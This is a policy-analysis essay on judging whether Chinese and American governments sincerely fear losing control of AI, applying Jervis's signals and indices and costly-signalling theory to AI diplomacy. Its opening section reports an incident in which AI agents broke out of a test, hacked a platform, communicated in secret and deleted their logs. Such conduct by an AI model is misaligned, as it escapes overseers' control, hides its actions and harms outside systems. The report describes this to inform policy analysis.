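# Signals and indices: how to judge whether a government really fears losing control of AI

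## What governments say about losing control of AI, and why rivals must judge it

Loss of control means that artificial intelligence (AI) systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. It differs from misuse, where a person directs a system to do harm, and from ordinary malfunction, where somebody notices the fault and switches the system off. The incidents so far have been small versions of it. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test at the American developer OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* reports that the agents had found a way to communicate in secret and had edited and deleted their activity logs, and that OpenAI learned of the breakout only when Hugging Face raised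 the alarm. People regained control of those agents. The larger worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models train their own successors, perhaps until nobody can control the result.

Officials in both China and the United States now say they have some fear of losing control of AI, the Chinese more consistently than the Americans. But a government that was pretending to be afraid would say the same things to gain an advantage. A country that trails in AI might hope to slow the leader, and the leader might hope to keep everyone else behind.

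Much American thinking about AI policy already rests on a guess about Chinese beliefs. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that the United States must slow down before somebody builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many of the people who make this argument to him first admit they are not experts on China.

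If American officials came to believe that Chinese leaders truly fear losing control of AI, they could accept more restraint at home. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise "(unpaced)" Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes the passage and reports that nobody in Washington had a clear answer on how big a lead would be enough. But Amodei's calculation assumes that Chinese projects would be unpaced. Leaders who feared losing control would have their own reasons to pace them, and the United States would then lose less by slowing down.

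They could also share incident data. This is risky because a warning about an AI accident reveals what a government's systems can do and where its defences failed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former officials who count this as a benefit of talks, because Washington would learn about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing would presumably learn the same about Washington. Sharing the data is worth that risk if the recipient mainly wants to prevent a repeat of the accident.

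Negotiated limits would require the most from both sides. The Los Angeles Times reported that top US officials doubt anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. If the Chinese government really feared losing control of AI, it would have a reason to comply even where inspectors couldn't look, though inspection would still be necessary.

Chinese officials must likewise judge whether the American government really fears losing control of AI, and by default they seem not to believe it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" take any American proposal to limit a capability to be a trap.

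### The Chinese record

In September 2024, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, guided the release of a national AI safety framework. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters explainer carried by NDTV. The September 2025 version added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence could trigger this, and introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later described that principle as a guard against threats to human survival. The third version, released in September 2026, warned of a self-accelerating trend in AI that could exceed human control, according to the Korea Times column *What happens when Chinese AI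 goes rogue?* (2026).

These are the clearest Chinese statements of the fear, because they treat AI itself as the danger, even when no foreign power or dissident is using it. The phrase "loss of control" does not always have this meaning. In May 2026 the same regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. There it seems to mean an engineering fault that a developer should be able to detect, block and recover from. A count of how often the phrase appears in Chinese documents would therefore mix different meanings.

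President Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". On 19 November, he told President Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, whose account appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). These statements put the subject at the top of the Chinese system, but the phrase "human control" is vague. It could refer to control over a runaway model, a weapon that picks its own targets, or a chatbot that contradicts the Party line.

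The Chinese text that drew most attention abroad is harder still to classify. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and so the head of China's main civilian spy service, published an essay in an outlet of the internet regulator. Readers came away with different essays:

- Reuters stressed foreign capability. Chen warned that advanced American models, among them Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure.
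- The Los Angeles Times stressed a warning that runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control.
- Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, introduces a French translation of the essay with the judgement that the Party worries above all about its own command of politics.
- The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), held that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is of humans using the technology to tear society apart.

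All of these can be true of one text. The Party could hardly survive an AI that nobody controls, so concern for its rule is a good reason to fear loss of control, and maybe the most believable one. But the remedies differ: a government that fears for its rule tightens censorship and central direction, and one that fears foreign models builds its own and hardens its networks. None of these measures requires an American partner or a slowdown in AI development.

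The plainest language came on 16 November, four days before Trump's press conference, when *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, ran an article on an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, collects the reactions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and some observers may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. The article contains no call to slow down, but it is about AI escaping control in the full sense, and Party members read the journal for doctrine.

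Officials and advisers did not support it. On 26 November Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank with links to Chinese intelligence, published a front-page article in the Central Party School's newspaper. The threats he listed were deepfakes, "cognitive manipulation" and biased algorithms that interfere with state decisions, and his remedies included stronger centralised Party leadership, less dependence on foreign technology and an AI-based network to detect risks, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). Almost all of these are matters of state security. In the same week the Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* ridiculed an American opinion article that had predicted a Chinese panic over AI. In early December Gao Wen, a member of the government's AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears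 should not restrict it. He made an exception for systems that exceed their design or change their own goals, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, which relayed his remarks from the South China Morning Post.

Gao grants that the dangerous kind of system may exist, but he still sees no case for slowing down in general.

### The American record

The United States has a shorter record, made up mostly of Trump's statements. In mid-September 2026, after the leading American developers called for a slower pace, he called the growing concern over AI a "hoax". He wrote that the only protection anyone needed from runaway AI was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China.

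Two months later Trump's tone began to change. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) still reported his older position. At that week's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good", but allowed that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) Back in Washington the next day, he told reporters that the problem with super intelligence is that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details on what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate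 them.

The two remarks are technically compatible, because a president can reject global rules and still want a private arrangement with one rival. The president's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. But no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and it concerns who fires the weapons more than whether anyone can stop a runaway model.

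A Chinese analyst who had only Trump's words would probably conclude that the American government was not afraid in September and was perhaps a little afraid in November. The conclusion about September may be wrong, because the Los Angeles Times reported that frontier models had "spooked" parts of the administration, which over the summer had come to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced systems. So a government can understate its fear in public as well as feign it.

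### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Xi and Biden authorised the first official talks on AI dangers when they met in California in 2023, and delegations met in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to US export controls on technology. That same year, the Chinese regulator released its first framework, which includes the passage on machines that compete with humans for control.

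There are a few ways to reconcile these. Sullivan thinks the Chinese were less convinced than the Americans that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task, and so found talk of extreme risks abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested in such systems, or as ignorant of their dangers, as it claimed. The diplomats in Geneva and the drafters in Beijing may also have had little to do with one another. The episode is a reason not to treat any single document as the view of "China". It is weaker evidence of what Chinese officials believed, because a delegation that suspects a trap has reason to play down a fear it holds. The two governments did agree in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

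The Trump administration at first let the subject drop, but returned to it in the spring of 2026, after Mythos's ability to break into computer systems had alarmed both governments. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start new talks. By mid-September, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought it "entirely unlikely" that even one session would take place before Xi's visit to Washington.

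That visit produced an agreement, which the two governments described differently. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for SI incidents. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts together. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "Super Intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. The agreement also had a bigger gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what counts as an incident and what each side would tell the other.

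Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to fill that gap, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing them on, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Reuters' sources, cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), said that in mid-November the emergency mechanism was still not operational and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen talks would work out ways to exchange warnings and methods for testing advanced systems. According to the Chinese account, the talks produced a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* recorded no major breakthrough. In early December the leaders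 were days away from a fourth meeting that year, a record, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### What sincere fear would imply

Observers disagree about how much of the Chinese fear is real, and also about what would follow if all of it were.

The most direct testimony comes from a US official who told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's essay accurately reflects private thinking inside Xi's government. If the official was drawing on intelligence, this is better evidence than anything Chen published. But the newspaper did not name the official or give the basis for the claim. Trump's team was also divided at the time over whether to negotiate with China at all, so the official may also have been trying to influence that debate.

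Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, relies on public sources. He sees growing concern in Beijing about losing control of AI, more frequent mentions of the risk in official speeches and documents, and close attention to American incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. He also observes that China seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it seems to fall behind. But a trailing government would want an agreement whether it feared losing control or only wanted the leader to stop. Remler has the second motive in mind when he warns about talks with a rival who pleads weakness, and the Los Angeles Times draws a comparison with earlier negotiations over trade and hacking that Washington came to regret.

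Remler's other point goes deeper, I think it fair to say, than the question of honesty.

He accepts that the Party would hate an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule, but argues that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees an international problem that needs a negotiated solution, particularly one negotiated from a position of disadvantage. A frightened government can act alone by testing its own models, holding back its own companies, or trying to get ahead of the danger.

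That last response is popular in both countries. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks that worry Americans. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, told a Washington forum in September that "you cannot do safety from second place". Both speak for companies with a commercial interest, but a sincere official could hold either view. A government's failure to slow down or offer a treaty is therefore weak evidence that it is pretending to be afraid, and an offer of talks is weak evidence that its fear is real.

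Public statements can't show whether either government really fears losing control of AI. A Chinese government that was only pretending to be afraid could have published the frameworks and the *Qiushi* article, and an American president without that fear could have promised joint guardrails. These statements are signals, a term the political scientist Robert Jervis introduced in 1970, and honest and deceptive states can both send them. A rival needs indices, Jervis's term for evidence that observers believe is tied to a state's real capabilities or intentions. Possible indices include the orders officials give in private, the people they promote, the computing power they set aside for safety, and the delays they impose on companies they want to win. The test for each, in both Beijing and Washington, is what would look different if the public statements were insincere.

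## Jervis's distinction between signals and indices

*The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) was the first book by the American political scientist Robert Jervis. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler recall that he described its "driving idea" as the question "why should we believe anything?" (in *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis*, edited by Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg, 2022).

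The book is about images, or what observers believe about a state's strength, its aims and the risks it will take. An image can change even when the state's forces stay the same. In October 1962, Soviet leaders abruptly revised their estimate of the risks the United States would run to keep missiles out of Cuba. Jervis pointed out in his opening pages that the military balance could hardly explain the change.

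Jervis defined signals as statements or actions whose meaning rests on "tacit or explicit understanding among the actors". He defined indices as statements or actions that "carry some inherent evidence that the image projected is correct", because observers believe them to be "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions". Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote these definitions in a roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

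Under Jervis's definitions, both signals and indices can be statements or actions. When a superpower dispersed its strategic bombers during the Cold War, the other side read this as a step towards nuclear war. Although the dispersal was an action and used fuel, Jervis classed it as a signal because its meaning was largely a convention. He suggested that the United States could instead announce that raising a mushroom-cloud flag over a missile base meant that Washington took an event very seriously. Once both governments knew the code, the flag would convey the same message as the bombers, and a bluffing government could raise it as easily as a serious one. A statement can also be an index, such as a minister's private remark that a foreign intelligence service overhears.

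The two governments have no agreed meaning for phrases as vague as "human control" in official statements about AI. A rival therefore has to work out what such a statement means before it can judge whether the statement is honest.

Jervis took the idea that states manage impressions from the sociologist Erving Goffman. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, Goffman separated the expression a person gives, mostly in words, from the expression he gives off without seeming to intend it. For example, a crofter's wife in the Shetland Islands serves local food to a visitor, listens politely to his compliments and watches how fast he lifts his fork. A visitor who knows she is watching can eat faster. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, Jervis applied these insights to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on threats and bargaining.

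Snyder describes indices as too costly, or too integral to a state's make-up, to fake. He equates them with what scholars now call costly signals, acts by which a pretender would lose more than it gained. The two overlap, but a government sends a costly signal to persuade somebody, while an index may have no intended audience. Jervis's own definition is more cautious than Snyder's. It requires only that observers believe the behaviour is tied to what it seems to reveal, and they may be wrong. Behaviour therefore counts as an index only while observers treat it as one. Stacie Goddard and Ronald Krebs, in Immerman and colleagues' collection, point to Jervis's chapters on "coupling" and "decoupling", in which states try to change what others infer from a given behaviour.

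### Why anyone listens to a signal

Even if a deceiver can send a signal as easily as an honest state, diplomats have reason to talk, partly because being caught in a lie damages a state's credibility. A rival that catches a state bluffing discounts that state's next warning, even if the warning is true. Jervis made this argument in 1970, and the political scientist Anne Sartori later developed it.

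Reputation works best at keeping signals honest among those who expect to be around for a long time. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explains that people apply for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, so something else has to keep them honest. States, by contrast, deal with the same few rivals for decades. Scholars still dispute how much reputation matters in practice, and Jervis himself was among the critics by 1984.

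Jervis gave other reasons why states might not lie freely. Some leaders object to lying on moral grounds. A state that benefits from the existing international order may want diplomats' statements in general to remain useful. A lie can also make a pretence real, because a neighbour may respond to feigned hostility in a way that makes real hostility the state's best course.

People who knew Jervis disagree about how much weight he gave to signals that carry no cost. Casler and Yarhi-Milo credit him with seeing that signals are credible only when costly words or deeds accompany them. Goddard and Krebs read him as saying that even costly behaviour needs interpretation, and that talk still matters because decision-makers rarely accept another state's account of its motives at face value but almost never ignore it.

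A government that feigns fear of AI avoids most of the reputational damage that lying can bring. A state that bluffs about going to war is exposed when its rival calls the bluff and it backs down. But if an AI catastrophe never comes, a government that feigned fear can say that its precautions worked or that everyone was lucky. It would probably be caught only if somebody leaked its private deliberations. The trap that Jervis described may matter more here, since a government's own officials also hear its speeches. If a leader spends ten years calling runaway AI a mortal danger for a foreign audience, the government's own regulators may come to believe it.

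Statements that are easy to make can also inform in a way that does not depend on reputation. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) begins with a case from the autumn of 1876, when Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied in private that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be contrary to German interests. Otto von Bismarck's government moved no troops and made no promise before its own public, and its reply was too vague to put much of its reputation at stake. Yet from then on the Russians expected Germany to support Austria, and one of their diplomats wrote that they gave up the idea of declaring war because of Bismarck's warning.

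Trager's explanation is that a threat risks a breach in relations that goes well beyond the immediate dispute. The threatened state may look for new allies, build arms or strike first. Germany would not have run that risk with Russia if it cared little about Austria, so the Russians could infer that it cared. The threat was still a costless signal in Trager's sense, because any harm to Germany would come from Russia's reaction and not from sending the message. In Trager's example, a sender who pays $100 to send a message has sent a costly signal, but if the message is free and leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender, the signal is costless, even though the sender ends up equally poor.

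The same mechanism can keep a job applicant honest. Someone without experience might lie to get a better-paid job, but has a reason not to if the job is airline pilot, because they would then have to fly the plane.

On Trager's account, a statement is informative only if being believed would have consequences that a government feigning fear would rather avoid. Most professions of fear about AI fail this test, because a feigning government wants the reaction it would get if it were believed. A private admission that a state laboratory had lost control of a model for two days might pass, since the rival could exploit the weakness or tighten export controls. A request for foreign inspectors might also pass, if the rival seemed likely to accept.

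A government's silence is also hard to interpret. In Trager's model, a resolved state sometimes hides its resolve because an open threat would give the other side time to prepare. A frightened government could have a similar reason to keep quiet if it expected its rival to demand more in return for cooperating once the rival knew about the fear.

### The theory behind an index

An index is convincing only because the observer has a theory about which kinds of state behave that way.

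Lawrence Freedman, in Immerman and colleagues' collection, summarises a good example, the dispute over Soviet arms that drew Jervis to his next book. Deterrence theorists assumed that the Soviet Union was aggressive, so they saw its military build-up as confirmation. Their critics held that Soviet leaders were responding to American policy, which treated them as aggressors and so looked to them like a grave threat. These critics saw the same build-up as evidence of fear. Both camps could agree on the number of missiles, and each new missile could make both more confident. They also drew opposite lessons for policy, because the firmness that would deter an aggressor would alarm a frightened state.

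A crash programme to build stronger AI would divide observers in the same way. Those who think frightened governments slow down would conclude that this one was not frightened, while those who agree with Anthropic's Sarah Heck that safety cannot come from second place might conclude that it was. Neither group can use the programme as an index until they have defended their theory of how frightened governments behave, preferably with earlier cases in which a government's private views later became public.

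### The same words in economics

Readers from economics may know the two terms from Spence, who defined them differently. In his model of hiring, an employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be and has to judge by observable attributes. Spence calls an attribute a signal if the applicant can change it, as with education, and an index if he cannot, as with race or sex. Age is also an index because, although it changes, the applicant has no control over it.

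Spence says in a footnote that he borrowed the distinction from Jervis's 1970 book and that he follows Jervis "sufficiently closely to warrant their transplantation". He seems to overstate the similarity, because Jervis's indices include statements and actions, which states choose. By Spence's definition, a secret order and safety compute would both be signals, because the government could have chosen otherwise. Almost the only indices of fear left would be facts that no government can now change, such as a past accident.

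Education is a signal in Spence's terms but looks more like an index in Jervis's. Spence remarks that a student need not think of himself as signalling, and employers need no agreed code to interpret a diploma, since they judge by how earlier recruits with diplomas turned out. Jervis's usage is the useful one for judging governments, because they choose nearly every act that could reveal a fear of AI.

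Spence and Jervis see the observer's role similarly, though. In Spence's account, employers use both signals and indices to estimate probabilities, then correct those estimates with experience. He notes that experience cannot correct a belief that discourages some people from applying at all, because the employer gets no evidence about them. The same problem can arise in diplomacy. Jake Sullivan says Chinese officials take every American proposal for a trap. If so, they will turn down the proposals that could have shown them to be wrong.

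### From intentions to beliefs

Jervis defined indices by their link to capabilities or intentions. Professed fear is a claim about belief, so judging it by indices takes a further step, because beliefs lead to action only in combination with what people want and what they think they can do.

Suppose two ministers each think there is a one in ten chance that the next generation of AI will escape control. The first expects a rival country to keep developing AI even if her own country pauses, and thinks the rival's system would be more dangerous, so she funds faster development at home. The second expects the rival to match a pause, and orders one. A third minister, who has no fear of losing control of AI, might also order a pause because a model talks too freely about politics. An observer who saw only these decisions would wrongly conclude that the second and third ministers shared a fear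 that the first did not.

One way around this is to look for actions that a fearful government would take under almost any combination of goals and options. Even the minister who is racing ahead should want to know how to shut a system down, who has the authority to do it, and which laboratories have already had near misses. These precautions would barely slow her down. If a government had taken none of them, that would be stronger evidence against its professed fear than a refusal to slow down, unless its officials had concluded that the precautions were useless.

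It also matters whose belief is in question. Casler and Yarhi-Milo recount in Gavin's roundtable that Churchill warned about Germany soon after Hitler took power, while Chamberlain did not reach a similar view until March 1939. In 1936, then, there was no single answer to whether "Britain" feared German aggression. Similarly, evidence about what an adviser in Beijing or a deputy secretary in Washington believes applies only to that person unless something connects it to the people who decide.

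Judging whether another government is afraid requires forming a belief about its beliefs, and Jervis's later work suggests that decision-makers do this poorly. According to Freedman's summary of that work, they assume their counterparts see the world as they do, seldom check, and are far more confident about the other side's perceptions than the evidence allows.

### Ten acts on one scale

The list below runs from pure signal to strong index. The order is a rough judgement and applies to both China and the United States. An observer could reasonably swap adjacent acts in the middle of the list.

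| Place | Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure signal) | A leader's speech saying that AI must stay under human control | A government with no fear at all can give the same speech for nothing. |
| 2 | A joint statement with the rival | Diplomats bargain over the wording, and each side can keep its own reading of it. |
| 3 | The signature of a treaty without inspections | A cheat can sign too, though it gives its rival a broken promise to complain about if the cheating comes out. |
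| 4 | A published rule that developers must test models for loss of control | The rule binds companies only if officials enforce it, and foreigners can read the text long before they can judge the enforcement. |
| 5 | A published budget line for research on controlling AI | The money has other uses, but officials can relabel old projects, and the sum may be trivial beside what they spend on stronger models. |
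| 6 | A private warning to the rival about an AI accident at home | The warning exposes a weakness that a pretender would rather hide, although a pretender could choose a harmless accident. |
| 7 | The promotion of an official known to worry about loss of control, with power over developers | This person can now obstruct projects that the leadership wants. Loyalty or factional politics may still explain the promotion. |
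| 8 | An order that delays a national champion's new model | The government gives up revenue and perhaps a lead. Censorship or a technical fault could be the real reason. |
| 9 | Unannounced safety compute in steady use | Processors that run safety tests cannot train a stronger model at the same time, and officials did not mean foreigners to notice. |
| 10 (strong index) | A secret order to cut off any model that resists shutdown, which the rival obtains by espionage | The order has little purpose unless officials think the danger is possible, and they wrote it for subordinates who would have to carry it out. |

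Cost explains only part of this ranking. Delaying a national champion may cost far more than writing a secret order, but the delay is public and has more possible motives.

An act's place on the scale also depends on its intended audience. The secret order would drop to somewhere near the speech if officials wrote it for a foreign spy to find. A leader who warns a closed meeting of provincial officials about runaway AI, unaware that a foreign intelligence service is listening, gives better evidence of fear than if he had said the same thing at a conference in Shanghai. The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion" is hard to place because its editors publish for Party members but know that foreign analysts read every issue.

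## When behaviour separates real fear from pretence

Delaying a national champion's new model came eighth on the scale, partly because of its cost, but cost alone is weak evidence of fear. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that a credible signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but need not be costly to the honest one. A delay could therefore hurt a frightened government badly and still be useless as evidence, if a government feigning fear would have accepted the same delay to be believed.

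### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops, that they can't recover whatever they do next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. An honest leader loses nothing by tying their hands, because they keep the commitment.

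In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't hold in every real case. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers part of an answer. Mobilising sinks costs but also raises a state's chances of winning, and a state can bluff in a model that includes both effects. Most real acts are mixed in this way, so an observer can't assume that a government is sincere just because it has made a sacrifice.

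Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Treating these separately gives two more types. With installment costs, the sender pays later, whatever it does. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, which the United States must guard, staff and maintain at a cost he puts at roughly $260 million a year. With reducible costs, the sender pays at once but recovers some of the outlay if it follows through. For example, bomb shelters save lives if the government that built them goes to war, but the money is wasted if it backs down.

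CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four types to AI in its brief *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Type | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing and registration of algorithms; large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models; votes in international bodies |
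| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost if it follows through | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow |

CSET wanted to show how governments and companies can reveal their intentions about AI in general, and its case studies cover military AI, AI that respects democratic values and the release of language models. Most of its examples are weak evidence of a fear of losing control of AI. A government that only wanted more control over its technology companies would also license algorithms and keep track of chips, and a company might pay for interpretable models because customers trust them more.

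Public commitments are more credible if somebody will punish a leader who breaks them. Such an audience may exist in the United States. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans opposed the development of superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But Yoder points out that a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for going back on a concession to an adversary. An American president would therefore commit himself more firmly by promising a safety test to voters than by promising one to Beijing. Quek cites research that finds these political penalties, known as audience costs, in authoritarian states as well, though Chinese citizens would need to know about a broken promise before they could object to it.

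The cost of holding back a model tests a government's sincerity only to the extent that its own officials care about that cost. Most of the lost revenue is the developer's, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about such costs differently from governments.

Reducible costs come closest to what Jervis meant by an index. US Air Force general Carl Spaatz argued that Soviet shelter-building could be one of the most significant indicators of Soviet intentions. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties. According to Quek, this was one of the key reports that reached Nikita Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. An administration that expected to fight would want hospital beds, even though they would not help it win.

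Governments could prepare for losing control of AI by, for example, keeping manual backups for the power grid or rehearsing how to cut off a data centre whose models no longer follow instructions. A government that was only pretending to be afraid would gain little from spending money on this. But the backups would also help against an ordinary foreign cyberattack, so they are stronger evidence that a government fears something than that it fears losing control of AI.

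### How advanced AI weakens these signals

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the four types of signal would still work for a country that expects to have very powerful AI. They are writing about restraint rather than fear, and want to know how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival, so that the rivals don't attack first. The rivals would fear a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let one country get its way on every front indefinitely. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible, but think other governments might still act on the fear of it.

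They identify two problems with costly signals. The power shift problem is that what a state can sacrifice today is small beside what it could gain later. A sum that looks enormous now may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and a dominant state might no longer care about its reputation abroad. The type shift problem is that a signal shows only what a government wants now. New people take office, and the same people may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach. Standard models of costly signals assume that a state's aims stay fixed.

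The shift in power weakens sunk and installment costs the most as signals. A state incurs them whatever it does later, so they leave it just as free to dominate its rivals. An aggressive state also has more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm, so it would willingly accept these costs. For tied hands to work, the penalty for breaking a promise would have to exceed the gains from domination. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and governments have almost no experience with such arrangements. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. A modest reassurance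 might then be enough to prevent an attack.

The power shift problem applies only partly to professed fear. A government that feigns fear to slow its rival and take the lead may stand to gain the same enormous advantage, and would then sacrifice a great deal to keep up the pretence. But a government that really expects to lose control of a very powerful system has much less reason to want one, so its fear would discourage it from cheating. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy actors will take greater risks than untrustworthy ones to achieve mutual cooperation. Real fear of losing control plausibly creates that difference.

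The type shift problem may be worse for fear than for restraint. Fear of AI can fade after a quiet year, or after engineers report that they have solved the problem, even if the same officials stay in office. It can also grow quickly. Trump went from calling concern over AI a "hoax" to promising "joint guardrails" in about two months. Installment costs are particularly vulnerable because, as Quek notes, a sender may stop incurring them. A government could track AI chips faithfully for two years, and its successor could then switch the system off. The earlier evidence would still be true, but it would be a poor guide to whether the country will keep a ten-year agreement.

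### A small model of delay

The following model is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a government delays its AI companies by *d* months. Each month it loses *c*, in revenue and in ground to its rival. If the rival believes the government's fear is real, the government gains *B*, perhaps a treaty or looser export controls. A government that really is afraid also values the added safety at *s* a month.

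A delay of *d* months costs a feigning government *cd*, so it will imitate a fearful one as long as *cd* is below *B*. The fearful government values the added safety at *s* per month, so its net cost is only (*c* − *s*)*d*, and it will accept the delay as long as that is below *B*. The two therefore behave differently only when the delay is longer than *B*/*c* and shorter than *B*/(*c* − *s*).

With *B* = 12, *c* = 3 and *s* = 2, these limits are 4 months for the pretending government and 12 months for the fearful one. Agreeing to a three-month delay would prove nothing, because either government would do it. Agreeing to six months would be convincing, because only the fearful government would accept that long a delay. If the rival insisted on fifteen months, neither would agree, and the rival might wrongly conclude that the fearful government had been pretending.

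| Situation | *B* | *c* | *s* | A feigning government delays for less than | A fearful government delays for less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 months | 12 months |
| Racing makes delay more expensive | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Belief is worth ten times as much | 120 | 3 | 2 | 40 months | 120 months |
| The rival offers a smaller reward | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 month | 3 months |
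| Delay adds no safety | 12 | 3 | 0 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Nobody is watching | 0 | 3 | 2 | No delay | No delay |
| Nobody is watching, and the fear is stronger | 0 | 3 | 4 | No delay | No limit |

Scholars of the security dilemma (in which states that only want safety end up threatening one another) have long argued about whether such a window exists. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), one side holds that peaceful states should always be able to find signals costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. In this model a window exists whenever *s* is above zero, but it can be too narrow to use. When racing raises *c* to 9, only delays between about 1.3 and 1.7 months distinguish the two governments. A six-week delay falls within that range, but a foreign observer could easily attribute it to an engineering problem.

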